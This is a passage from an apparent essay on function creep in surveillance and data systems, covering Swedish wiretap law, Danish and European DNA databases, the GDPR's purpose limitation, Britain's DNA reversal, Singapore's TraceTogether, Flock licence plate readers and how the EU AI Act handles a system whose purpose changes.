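| 1973 | Measures such as phone tapping against foreigners thought to belong to terrorist organisations, whom Sweden could not deport because of the danger they would face | Court order for tapping; usually no more than three people a year |
| 2007 | Wider electronic surveillance by the Security Service against terrorism and certain other national security crimes | "Particular reasons to assume" that a specific person would commit such a crime |
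| 2012 | Access to past communications records, including where a phone had been | Particular importance for preventing or detecting crimes that could bring two years or more in prison; agencies approved their own requests |

In 1973 lawmakers described the measure as a serious departure from Swedish legal principles, acceptable only because it affected so few people. In 2007 the government cited the 1973 law as a precedent to show that its much broader proposal was nothing new.

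But Sweden took 34 years to extend the 1973 measures to its own citizens. After the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered doing so and concluded that further exceptions were "out of the question". An inquiry the next year also rejected wider powers, although it knew that terrorism wasn't declining. Sweden extended the measures only after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the later bombings in Madrid and London. The existing measures made the extension easier to defend, but Swedish politicians still had to want it.

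Surveillance also became more intrusive without any change in the law's wording. For decades, Swedish legislators repeated almost word for word that communications metadata (the record of who called whom, when and from where) was much less sensitive than the content of calls. In the 1960s, this assessment applied to a list of numbers dialled from a landline, but later it also applied to a mobile phone's position from minute to minute.

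Naarttijärvi distinguishes function creep from a "safeguard rollback", in which the purpose of a power stays much the same while the protections around it weaken. The 2007 law at first required evidence that a particular individual would commit a serious crime. The Security Service rarely had such evidence, and when it did, it could usually open an ordinary investigation. A 2015 reform therefore lowered the standard. If an organisation posed a significant risk, it was now enough that a member might be likely to support its crimes. The aim was still to prevent terrorism, so checking only the law's purpose would not have revealed the change.

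*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) similarly argues that the concept of function creep explains how a system comes to do more than its designers meant, but not how it can shift direction while its official purpose stays the same. For example, a welfare office might keep using the same program to manage benefits, while staff gradually use it less to find people who need help and more to find people to sanction.

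### Momentum, creative users and networks

Some explanations attribute function creep to technology's own momentum. Aberystwyth University associates this view with technological determinism and describes it as treating technology as a "self-expanding force" outside human control. Writers on surveillance often connect the idea with Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977), though the best-known mechanisms Winner describes depend on ordinary human behaviour.

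One mechanism is "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have, as Mars Hill Audio's *Book excerpt* explains. For example, a police force with a DNA database starts to look for crimes that DNA can solve. Koops treats reverse adaptation as closely related to function creep. Another mechanism is "technological drift", in which people commit themselves to technological systems gradually and don't realise how hard it will be to get out, as The Society Pages summarises it. Neither mechanism requires machines to have goals of their own.

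Data may make function creep especially easy. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who says the statistical tools that predict which customers will switch phone companies can also help track terrorists. Andrejevic calls the temptation to reuse data for new purposes "all but irresistible". An analyst with a customer database may only need to write another query to use it for something new, whereas a factory usually needs new machinery to make a different product.

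In *It all happened so slowly*, Dahl and Sætnan (2009) pay more attention to the users. They studied forensic DNA databases, mainly Norway's, which expanded considerably in September 2008. They attribute creep to creative users, technologies that different people can interpret differently, and shifts in the "moral terrain" after a system is in place. Through such a shift, a public that would have rejected a DNA register of minor offenders at the outset may accept it after living with a register of murderers for ten years, because storing DNA no longer seems strange.

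Bøge and Lauritsen (2017), in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, reject the idea of momentum more firmly. They use actor-network theory, a sociological approach that studies how people, rules and objects become connected and counts all of them as "actors". They hold that a technology spreads only when someone takes it up, usually changing it in the process, and that it stops when no one does. They criticise the view that a technology spreads by itself unless society resists, which leaves only the resistance to explain. Creep happens when people rearrange the links between the watchers, the watched, the law and the equipment to suit a new purpose. Getting all of these to fit together well enough can be hard work.

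These accounts lead to different expectations. If technology has momentum, we would expect most databases to gain new uses unless somebody resists. If creep requires creative users and a good fit between many elements, we would expect it to begin in particular places, for local reasons, and sometimes to fail for lack of effort or money even when nobody objects.

### The Danish DNA database

In May 2000, after six years of political debate, the Danish parliament passed a law creating a national police DNA database. The database was for investigating a short list of serious crimes, such as homicide, sexual assault, battery, arson and terrorism, and the police could register only people charged with one of them. Burglary never came up in the debates or the official documents. According to Bøge and Lauritsen, the database held the profiles of about 400 people and 300 unidentified samples in January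 2001, when it produced its first matches, all of which were for burglars.

In the autumn of 2000, police on the Danish island of Bornholm worked out a way to use the new database against what they called an epidemic of burglaries.

The new use depended partly on a better DNA test. The older method needed a visible amount of blood or semen, which burglars seldom leave. The newer one, based on the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), copies tiny quantities of DNA until they can be analysed, so the saliva on a cigarette butt could now be enough. The Bornholm police had also noticed that burglars tended to leave cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles behind.

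The rest depended on a gap in the law. The police couldn't register a known person charged with burglary, but they could register unidentified traces from any crime scene. They put the pieces together like this:

1. Officers searched burgled premises for bottles and cigarette butts that the burglar had probably left.
2. The laboratory made DNA profiles from the saliva, and the national police stored them as unidentified traces.
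3. When the police charged someone with burglary, they took a blood sample and made a profile of that person.
4. They compared this profile with the stored traces but didn't add it to the database, because that would have been illegal.

In early 2001 one suspect's profile matched four unidentified traces. The police widened their investigation and eventually charged the suspect with 44 counts of burglary and theft. The result became public, the national police reportedly followed the case closely, and over the next few years most other districts adopted the method. Some adapted it, as in Copenhagen, where officers raiding hashish markets collected butts and bottles to link dealers to the stalls they had abandoned when the police arrived.

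By 2004 the database held far more unidentified profiles from burglaries than all other profiles combined. In 2005 parliament agreed to let the police register burglars, drug dealers and most other people charged with crimes that carry prison sentences. When Bøge and Lauritsen wrote in 2017, the police could register people charged with an offence that carried a possible sentence of 18 months or more. The police had by then registered more than 110,000 people, about 275 times as many as in January 2001.

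The case fits Koops's definition well, including the less obvious parts. Nobody hid the new practice, which had been in the news since the Bornholm arrest. The police apparently stayed within the law throughout, which shows that a lawful use can still lie outside a system's proper activity. Until 2005, nobody examined the overall change from a register for a few grave crimes to an everyday tool against theft. Parliament did then make an open decision, but after four years of successful investigations, a vote against registering burglars would have taken away something the police already had, which it would not have done in 2000.

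A defender of the police could reply that the database's use didn't change in kind, since it matched traces to suspects in both 2000 and 2005. Whether that is right depends on why Danes accepted the database. Burglary is a natural extension if they accepted it because DNA is a good way to identify criminals, but not if they accepted it because murder and rape are grave enough to justify storing people's genetic profiles. The definition doesn't settle which reason applied, but it makes clear that this is what the two sides would be arguing about.

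Momentum doesn't explain well how the practice began. The new laboratory test was not unique to Bornholm, but the new use started there, where the police had a burglary problem and an idea for addressing it. Momentum better explains the later years, when one district after another adopted a method that was already working. Bornholm clearly had the creative users that Dahl and Sætnan describe. The 2005 vote may reflect a shift in moral standards, but politicians could also have simply seen good results.

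Bøge and Lauritsen add that the officers' creativity would not have been enough without the newer test, which produced the profiles, and a law loose enough to let them store those profiles. This is useful to anyone who writes such rules, because the wording of the law was the only one of these elements that parliament controlled. Parliament had regulated in detail which people could go into the database but left the rule on traces very broad.

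Their theory can't predict function creep because it gives no way to judge in advance whether the elements fit together. Whether or not creep occurs, a researcher can explain the outcome afterwards by saying that the elements did or didn't fit.

### The European exchange of DNA data

Danish police also began to use the DNA database for other countries' investigations, and by 2004 this was normal practice. The head of the national police's DNA section estimated that the database held a couple of hundred profiles from unsolved crimes abroad. Exchanging profiles with other countries had helped connect a Danish man to a murder in Norway.

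A much larger plan followed on 27 May 2005, when seven European countries signed a treaty in Prüm, Germany, to link their police DNA databases. Important parts of the treaty became European Union law in June 2008. A police force in one country would send a profile to the others and receive an automatic answer of "hit" or "no hit" within 15 minutes. The network was due to be ready by August 2011.

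Some member states had no DNA database in 2008 and had to create one, and several governments struggled to find a parliamentary majority for the changes in national law. A DNA profile records a person's variants at chosen points in the genome, called markers, and countries had chosen different markers. Two profiles could be compared only at the markers they shared, which made accidental matches more likely.

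The size of the network made this worse. Suppose two unrelated people have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching at the shared markers. Checking 10,000 crime-scene traces against a million profiles takes 10 billion comparisons, so the police should expect about ten false matches. Geneticists from across Europe had to agree on a common set of markers, which countries then added to their own.

Software caused the longest delay. Many countries had written their own database programs, which couldn't communicate with the others, and replacing them was slow and expensive. According to Bøge and Lauritsen, the network worked in 2017 for core countries such as Germany, but Denmark and some others were still not fully connected. Britain's database, the largest in the Union, was also about to drop out because Britain was leaving.

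Governments had signed a treaty, passed a law and set a deadline, but the system was still late, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that surveillance spreads by itself unless society resists. On Bornholm, a few police officers had changed the purpose of a national database within months, with no new law or software.

The comparison has limits, though. The Prüm network began with an openly negotiated treaty, so under Koops's definition it looks more like a declared change of policy than function creep. The informal exchanges before 2005 fit the term better and seem to have gone smoothly. The obstacles were also mostly practical, and engineers and geneticists were gradually removing them. Incompatible software delayed the network but didn't give anyone a reason to abandon it. *Trends in forensic DNA database*, a later review, describes cross-border exchange of DNA data as a common trend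 of the past two decades.

### What if repurposing is normal?

Kornweitz objects to treating function creep as a departure from how a system normally works, and calls it the "modus operandi" of algorithmic systems. Companies build face recognition and similar systems to have many uses, and that flexibility is a large part of what they sell. On this view, someone who warns that a shop's face recognition might "creep" into monitoring its staff is mistaking the product's main feature for a fault.

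The essay also argues that the usual way of talking about creep protects the people who run these systems. Treating each harmful reuse as an exception implies that the system is basically under control and only needs repair. Kornweitz thinks that how a system's original purpose was defined reflects the interests of powerful groups, so it's worth looking at whom a stated purpose would have protected and whom it left out.

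In Syria, a use that people only thought possible put aid workers at risk, even though the system was still doing what it had done before. The United Nations World Food Programme partners with local organisations that enter aid recipients' biometric data into a database called SCOPE. When the programme announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics company with ties to intelligence agencies, Syrian Red Crescent workers feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to the United States and would retaliate. The World Food Programme said that Palantir had no access to the SCOPE data.

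Kornweitz is right that preventing harm requires watching for more than changes in a system's activity. But that doesn't mean the Syrian case was function creep. If the term covers uses that haven't happened, it applies to nearly every database in the world, and no one can use it to decide which ones to worry about.

The main objection to Koops is also weaker than it first seems, because something can be common and still call for a debate each time it happens. Koops's definition requires only that people fail to recognise a change as transformative, not that creep be rare, and that failure is probably more likely if repurposing is routine. Koops also doesn't treat creep as purely technical, since the paper relates it to ideas from public policy such as the ratchet effect, where a change is much easier to make than to undo.

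The objection is much stronger against the words "proper activity". The Danish database had a proper activity because parliament had written one down. A face recognition program sold to shops, employers and police forces has no single job to depart from. For such a product, it makes more sense to look for a proper activity in each setting, such as one shop's reason for buying the program, than in the software.

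*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents in China, describes how a tracing authority set up for serious crime might later trace people over administrative offences or civil disputes. Requiring a legal order for each trace helps only while the law keeps the list of acceptable orders short. The paper therefore classes function creep as a governance risk that technical design can't remove.

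### A word that condemns

Few people describe a change they like as function creep. Bøge and Lauritsen complain that scholars mostly use the term to criticise surveillance and seldom to analyse anything. The label can take the place of an argument. Someone who says that the Bornholm police let the database creep implies that the police did wrong, without saying whom they harmed or why burglary victims had a weaker claim on the technology than others.

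Some writers avoid the problem by using the word neutrally. Bøge and Lauritsen use "creep" to mean the spread and transformation of a technology, which may be good or bad. Prins (2011), in *Function creep*, calls it an inherent feature of innovation that also carries risks. Prins argues that people often overlook one of these risks, the loss of data quality. An address list accurate enough for sending newsletters may not be accurate enough for deciding which door the police should break down.

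Koops accepts that the term "function creep" is pejorative and defends it for that reason. Someone who calls a change function creep is pointing out that it was a change in kind, though it looked like more of the same, and is asking for the debate that people skipped. Those responsible should then explain why the new use fits what the system is supposed to do and, where necessary, take steps to make it more acceptable.

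That defence is reasonable as long as people use the term "function creep" to open a discussion. The term puts the burden of proof on whoever changed the system, and a critic could abuse this by calling any new use function creep and waiting for a justification. A fair critic would at least state the system's original purpose, list the steps that led to the new use, and explain how the result is different in kind.

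The term "function creep" is less helpful when people use it to oppose a first step because of where later steps might lead. This is a slippery-slope argument. *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* argues that such arguments exploit people's imperfect ability to make distinctions and stick to them, but that people are also imperfect at telling good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones, so by the same reasoning they ought not to use them at all. The Swedish record supports some caution about these arguments, since a critic who warned in 1973 that the new law would lead to broader surveillance would have been wrong for more than thirty years before being right.

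### How far case studies can go

Nearly all the evidence on function creep comes from studies of single systems, and researchers often choose a system because its uses have already expanded. Dahl and Sætnan chose the Norwegian DNA database soon after a large expansion, and drew on government documents, parliamentary debates and interviews. *Scientific citizenship's youngest domain* (2021) covers newborn screening in Norway at a time when such programmes were testing for many more conditions and interest in other uses of the results was growing.

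Studies like these are useful for showing how creep happens. Without the details about cigarette butts and unidentified traces, readers would know that the Danish database grew but not how. A well-chosen case can also refute a general claim, as the European exchange refutes the claim that surveillance spreads automatically.

Case studies can't show how common function creep is. Suppose 15 of 100 public databases acquire a contested new use, and researchers write ten case studies, all about databases from those 15. Someone who reads all ten will see creep in every case, though the true rate is 15 percent. Case studies could also understate creep, because researchers are unlikely to study a change that nobody notices. Case studies of creep also reveal little about how well safeguards work. If every system in the literature had a legal limit that failed, the literature leaves out the limits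 that worked.

Comparing many countries is one way around the problem. *Forensic DNA databases in European countries* classified the laws of 22 countries, counting Scotland separately, by their rules for adding and removing profiles. Nine countries, including Denmark, Finland and Austria, had laws with expansive effects, and 13, including Germany, France and Sweden, had laws with restrictive effects. Police in all these countries had broadly the same technology, so technology alone can't explain how widely they collect DNA. But the comparison describes the laws at one point in time, and a country with an expansive law may have had it from the beginning. To measure creep, researchers would have to choose a set of databases when they are new, record each one's purpose, and return to all of them years later, including those whose uses hadn't expanded.

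## What has stopped or reversed function creep?

European Union (EU) law deals with function creep mainly through purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation that collects data for a stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. The current version of the rule is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Elsewhere, court rulings, new statutes and cancelled contracts have limited or reversed new uses.

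### How purpose limitation works

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from later using it in ways incompatible with those purposes. They may use the data for a new purpose if it is compatible with the original one. They may also use it for an incompatible purpose if the people concerned consent, or if a law allows it for reasons such as public security.

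Without consent or such a law, the organisation has to consider at least the five factors in Article 6(4). The company gate in the previous section, for example, records who enters so that strangers stay out. Suppose the company now wants to use last year's records for two other purposes.

| Factor in Article 6(4) | A report on each worker's punctuality | Hourly head counts for planning the canteen |
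|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Weak, since keeping strangers out has little to do with judging staff | Also weak |
| Context, including the relationship between the people and the organisation | Staff had to use the gate, and the employer has power over them | Same relationship, but the company isn't judging anyone |
| Nature of the data | Ordinary, though regular absences could hint at illness or religion | Totals only |
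| Possible consequences for people | A warning, lost pay or dismissal | Shorter queues |
| Safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes | Little help, because the report has to identify people | The company removes names before counting |

The punctuality report would probably fail the test, and the head counts would probably pass. Neither result is certain, because the GDPR doesn't specify how much weight each factor should get. The company also carries out the test itself, so a regulator may never see the company's reasoning unless a worker complains.

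Even if it fails the test, the company could announce that it will start using gate records to check attendance next month, provided it has a lawful basis and uses only records collected from then on. The rule works here mostly by making the company declare the new use openly, which is the step Koops finds missing in function creep.

Some reuse doesn't have to pass the compatibility test. The GDPR treats archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics as compatible with the original purpose if the organisation takes suitable precautions. The regulation doesn't cover anonymous data, purely household activities or national security. Police forces investigating crime follow a separate EU directive.

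### Broad purposes and police exceptions

One criticism of purpose limitation is that an organisation can choose a purpose so broad that hardly any use conflicts with it. If the company had said it collects gate records for "site management", it could argue that this always included checking punctuality. The EU's data protection authorities said in a 2013 opinion that phrases such as "marketing purposes" are usually too vague, but the law sets no exact standard.

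While advising more than 100 startups, von Grafenstein found that founders could rarely predict what they would be doing the following month, let alone how they would later want to use their data (*The Principle of Purpose Limitation in Data Protection Laws*, 2018). New businesses therefore struggle to state precisely why they collect data, and critics often see purpose limitation as a barrier to innovation. Von Grafenstein concludes that it can protect people and even help innovation if combined with more detailed standards that industry and regulators develop together, but notes that researchers have hardly studied its effect on innovation.

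Another criticism is that the exceptions are widest for policing and security, where researchers have documented many of the best-known cases of function creep. The police directive also includes purpose limitation, but police may reuse data for another policing purpose if a law authorises it and the reuse is necessary and proportionate. A parliament can also pass a law that opens other organisations' data to the police. The Danish parliament voted to add burglars to the DNA database, so a rule like this would at most have let a court review whether the law went too far.

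### Britain destroys its DNA samples

A court ruled that Britain had gone too far with its police DNA database, which began operating in 1995. The police originally had to destroy the DNA of people who were not convicted. Laws passed in 2001 and 2003 let them keep DNA indefinitely, first from anyone charged with a qualifying offence and then from anyone arrested for one, including children as young as ten. According to Skinner and Wienroth's *Was this an ending?*, the database grew from about 737,000 personal profiles in 2000 to 5.6 million in 2008.

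In *S. and Marper v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in December 2008 that the "blanket and indiscriminate" retention of unconvicted people's DNA and fingerprints violated their right to private life. Two people who had been charged but not convicted brought the case after asking the police to delete their records and losing in the British courts.

The Labour government tried to change as little as it could. It proposed keeping the profiles of unconvicted adults for six years and letting ministers set the rules without a new act of Parliament. Two parliamentary committees objected that the matter was too important to settle that way. Parliament passed an act in 2010, but Labour lost the election before putting it into effect. The new coalition, which included many critics of what they called the "database state", passed a stricter law, the Protection of Freedoms Act,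 in 2012.

Between December 2012 and September 2013, the authorities destroyed about 7,753,000 DNA samples and deleted about 1,766,000 profiles. A sample is biological material, such as cells from a cheek swab, that contains a person's whole genetic makeup, while a profile records only the chosen markers. Under the new law, the police must normally destroy each new sample once they have a profile from it.

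The judgment forced the government to act, but the outcome also depended on British politics. Campaign groups such as GeneWatch UK had spent years criticising the database, and the election brought their allies to power. Scotland already had a stricter system, so ministers could copy its rules instead of inventing new ones.

The police gave up little they were using, which helped. Matching relies on DNA profiles, and they kept those of convicted people. Each sample cost about 90 pence a year to store and 3 pence to destroy, so storing 7.75 million samples cost about £7 million a year. Skinner and Wienroth consider it debatable whether the samples were destroyed because of what they might reveal, because they had little current use, or because they cost money to keep.

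Deleting the right profiles was much harder, because officials had to check each person's arrests and convictions in a separate computer system. The official who oversaw police use of biometric data called full compliance "an impossible task" and acknowledged that the police had wrongly kept thousands of people's records.

The database also remained large after the reversal. The police can still hold the profiles of convicted adults indefinitely, and by 2016 the database covered more than five million people, which Skinner and Wienroth say is more than at the time of the judgment. The concern about DNA didn't extend to other police collections, such as a database of almost 20 million facial images.

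### Singapore limits police use of contact-tracing data

Singapore restricted a new use much faster. In March 2020, its government launched TraceTogether, a phone app that used Bluetooth to record which users had been near one another, to help officials trace people exposed to COVID-19. Ministers assured the public that the government would use the data only for contact tracing.

On 4 January 2021, a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations. The Criminal Procedure Code already gave them a general power to demand evidence, and they had used it to obtain the data in a murder case. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister who had given the earlier assurance, admitted he had not thought of the code when he gave it. By the time of the announcement, almost 80 percent of residents had joined the programme.

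After public criticism, parliament passed a law on 2 February that let police use the data only to investigate seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Officials who misused the data could go to prison for up to two years. The law also required the government to stop collecting the data and delete it once the programme was no longer needed. The government shut TraceTogether down in 2023 and deleted the data, except for some from the murder case.

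This was a partial reversal, because the original promise had ruled out all police use. The government probably acted quickly because contact tracing needed people's cooperation. People who distrusted the app could leave their phones at home, whereas people arrested by the British police couldn't refuse to give a DNA sample.

### Flock's licence plate readers

Drivers can't easily avoid the licence plate readers that Flock Safety, an American company, supplies to police forces. Its roadside cameras photograph passing vehicles and record the plate, make, colour, time and place. Police can search the records from their own cameras and from those of other agencies that share data with them. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, reports that 75 percent of Flock's police customers have joined the company's national search network.

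Flock promotes the system for finding stolen cars, missing people and violent criminals. On a page called *How Flock Protects*, the company also promises "purpose limitation", but means something much weaker than the European rule. An officer has to enter a public-safety reason for each search, and the system records it. Each police agency decides which reasons are acceptable.

Flock has a stricter policy on immigration. It says it doesn't work with federal agencies on immigration enforcement. It adds in *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, has no contract with Flock and no direct access to Flock's cameras.

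ICE still got information from the cameras by asking local police. In *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*, 404 Media reported more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. The evidence was search logs that police in Danville, Illinois, released under a public records law. Officers elsewhere had searched Danville's cameras, giving reasons such as "ICE" and "immigration".

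Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, replied in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that cooperating with federal agencies is "a local decision". Two months later, in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), Langley admitted some of Flock's public statements had been inaccurate. The company had run limited trials with two agencies of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, to combat human trafficking and fentanyl. Langley said Flock had paused the trials and would keep federal users out of its statewide and national searches.

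Those changes don't stop a local officer from searching on ICE's behalf. In Florida, the governor enrolled nearly 800 wildlife officers in a programme that gives local and state police some immigration powers. 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reports that they used Flock to search for ICE. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that many agencies also let Flock's cameras check passing plates against an FBI list that includes people wanted by ICE.

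Immigration searches are a small share of the total, at least going by the reasons officers enter. The ACLU cites reporting from Virginia that outside agencies searched drivers' records more than 7 million times in a year, including 3,000 searches related to immigration (about 1 in 2,300). The true share may be higher, because S.T.O.P., a group that campaigns against surveillance, says some New York officers appear to have hidden immigration searches by entering vague reasons or none.

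### School places and loud music

*More License Plate Reader Mission Creep* (2026) describes more ordinary uses that EFF found in the logs of millions of Flock searches. In one case, the police force of Buford City Schools, a Georgia district of about 6,000 students, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether families lived in the district. These made up more than half of the force's searches, and some covered more than 5,800 camera networks across the country.

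The district defended the searches, saying its schools are highly sought after and people lie about their addresses to get in. Police in Delhi Township, Ohio, who ran 35 such searches, said they were investigating forms they already suspected were false. They promised to document the searches more clearly.

EFF also found that officers at 26 agencies had searched the cameras over noise complaints, and that several agencies had logged employment or background checks as the reason for a search. But these short entries can be misleading. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, entered "Employment Background", but their chief said the actual reason was a possible breach of a protective order, discovered during a background check.

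EFF campaigns against these systems and says that mass surveillance with licence plate readers "should not exist", so it has a reason to publicise the worst examples. It describes only hundreds of searches in detail, out of millions. But the officers themselves recorded the reasons for the searches, and Buford and Delhi Township confirmed the practice. The findings are good evidence that these uses occur and that the system allows them, but not of how common they are nationally.

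The school searches fit the idea of function creep better than most of the scandals that have damaged Flock, because Buford's officers were doing what their employer wanted. The Institute for Justice, which is suing two cities over such cameras, lists 197 incidents in *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). Many involve officers who allegedly tracked former partners or other people they knew. An officer who stalks someone is misusing the system, and police forces have fired and prosecuted people for it.

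### Flock's new safeguards

In June 2025, Flock introduced a filter that blocks searches of Illinois cameras if the officer enters a reason that state law forbids. ACLU of South Dakota's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* says officers easily got around it. The filter can only check what the officer types, so an officer could enter "investigation" and still run the search.

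*Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) announced further changes in August. Flock cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven, though existing customers keep their current periods and detectives can save records for an active investigation. By the end of 2026, all police customers will have to use software that flags unusual searches, and officers will have to enter a case code except in emergencies. Agencies will also be able to limit the offences for which others may search their cameras.

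*Clocking Flock*, in the trade magazine Security Management, points out that many of these changes depend on customers to enforce them. The new software might catch an officer who looks up the same car every night. It's less likely to stop a use the whole agency supports, because the agency's own administrators review the flagged searches.

Langley says that Flock helps police solve more than a million crimes a year, and that in July 2026 it detected over 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen cars. Laperruque argues in *Unless Flock is Reined In, Mass Video Surveillance Will Grow* (2026) that there is no real evidence that the cameras cause large drops in crime. Both could be right, since cameras can help police find stolen cars without deterring theft.

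### Cancelled contracts and state laws

According to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026), the campaign group Secure Justice counts 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. Flock said in January that it worked with more than 6,000 communities, so the total is equivalent to less than 4 percent of that number. Cancelling doesn't always get rid of the cameras. In Dayton, Minnesota, two reappeared after the city ended its contract.

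State legislatures have been slower. News From The States reported that at least 16 considered bills on licence plate readers in 2025, but only Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia passed them. In 2026, lawmakers in 35 states proposed nearly 100 bills. A Colorado bill that would have required warrants failed in April. *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California's legislature has now failed five times to regulate the cameras.

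Washington state passed one of the more detailed laws in March 2026. According to American Immigration Council and IRIS, it limits police to certain investigations, such as those into felonies, stolen vehicles and missing people. It bans searches for immigration enforcement and requires police to delete data after 21 days and to get a warrant for data held by private vendors.

Governors can act faster than legislatures. *Texas and Florida Step Back from ALPRs* (Alajaji and Schwartz, 2026) reports that on 28 August 2026 the governor of Texas banned state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. Three days later, Florida ordered local police to remove licence plate readers from land along state highways within 30 days. These orders limit where the cameras are and who pays for them, but not what police may search for.

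### Comparing the restraints

The British, Singaporean and American cases involve six kinds of restraint, which take effect at different times and can fail for different reasons.

| Restraint | When it takes effect | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | When someone proposes a new use | A purpose narrow enough to exclude something |
| Access rules | When someone asks for the data | A clear list of permitted uses, and honest requests |
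| Logs | After the search | Accurate entries and someone who reads them |
| Warrants | Before the search | A judge who is willing to refuse |
| Deletion | After a set period | Systems that can find and erase the right records |
| Expiry dates | On a date fixed in advance | Lawmakers who are willing to let the power lapse |

A declared purpose did little by itself. Singapore's promise couldn't override an existing police power, and "public safety" is broad enough to include a noise complaint. Access rules are stronger if they name the permitted uses, as the laws of Singapore and Washington do, but those uses can still be worded too broadly. Delhi Township's police pointed out that lying about where a child lives may be a felony, so a rule that allows searches for any felony might still allow some school residency checks.

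Outsiders know about the school and immigration searches only because the searches were logged. Logs don't prevent a search, though, and their usefulness depends on what officers enter. In Norfolk, Virginia, three vague reasons ("cj", "stolen" and "inv") accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches, and one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing. Several states have blocked public access to licence plate data, and in some cases to information derived from it. EFF opposes these restrictions because they make outside checks harder.

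Warrants could stop a search before it does harm. A judge would be unlikely to approve a nationwide search over loud music. Flock supports independent audits but opposes warrants, which it says would burden officers and make the cameras much less effective, according to TechSpot's *Flock backs state rules for its license plate cameras* (2026). A planned Utah bill includes an exception for emergencies, which would answer part of that objection. The exception wouldn't help with routine searches for stolen cars, where the delay might matter but nobody is in danger.

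Deletion also protects people against uses that nobody has thought of yet, because the police can't search records that no longer exist. If a camera records the same car twice a day, a 30-day limit leaves up to 60 records to search and a seven-day limit leaves 14. New Hampshire requires police to delete most plate data within three minutes. A police chief in Washington state objected that even three days has "no investigative value" (Axios, *Washington eyes limits on license plate data*, 2026). Flock's own analysis suggests that a week is often enough, since more than 90 percent of searches without a full plate number take place within that time. But deletion can't prevent uses that happen as a car passes, such as checking its plate against a list of people wanted by ICE.

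Expiry dates work best when the original purpose has a natural end, as contact tracing did. When it has none, as with car theft, lawmakers can still set a date and require a new vote to continue, though supporters often win that vote. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set expiry dates for 16 surveillance powers, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The other two lapsed in 2020, after several renewals.

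## What do current AI rules require when a use changes?

Purpose limitation restricts what organisations may do with personal data. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers AI systems themselves and bases most of its duties on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, and a larger group of high-risk uses, such as CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring. Companies may sell high-risk systems that meet detailed requirements.

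The same software can fall into different classes depending on its use. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include examples that would fit the smile detector described earlier. A broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile on camera, because counting smiles isn't emotion recognition. A games company that studies players' faces to see whether they are frustrated uses a high-risk system. An employer that does the same to its workers breaks the law, unless it has a medical or safety reason.

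### Intended purpose in the AI Act

Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is what the provider says it is for. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as a use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The definition would include innocent uses, such as a personnel officer trying a meeting-notes tool on job interviews. This part of the Act requires only providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of the intended purpose.

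Deployers of high-risk AI systems must follow the provider's instructions, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must also assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. Unlike an American doctor, who may prescribe a drug for uses beyond its label, a deployer that goes beyond the instructions breaches its own duties and may also take on the provider's.

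Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a person or company becomes the provider of a high-risk system by putting their own name on one, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that particular system.

### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose a retailer licenses a general chatbot and connects it to the inbox where job applications arrive. The retailer's program sends the chatbot a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, works through almost the same case:

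1. Ranking applicants is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.
2. The chatbot's provider didn't put it on the market as a high-risk system.
3. The retailer has changed the chatbot's purpose, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though the model itself is the same as before.

The retailer must now manage the system's risks, test its accuracy, write technical documentation and design it so that people can oversee it. It must also carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring systems, the provider does this check itself. The retailer then registers the system in an EU database and keeps monitoring it in use.

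Much of this is hard for a company that didn't build the model, so Article 25 requires the original provider to hand over documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The retailer could then have all of a provider's duties but little of the information needed to fulfil them. It could still negotiate for help, since the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on information and access.

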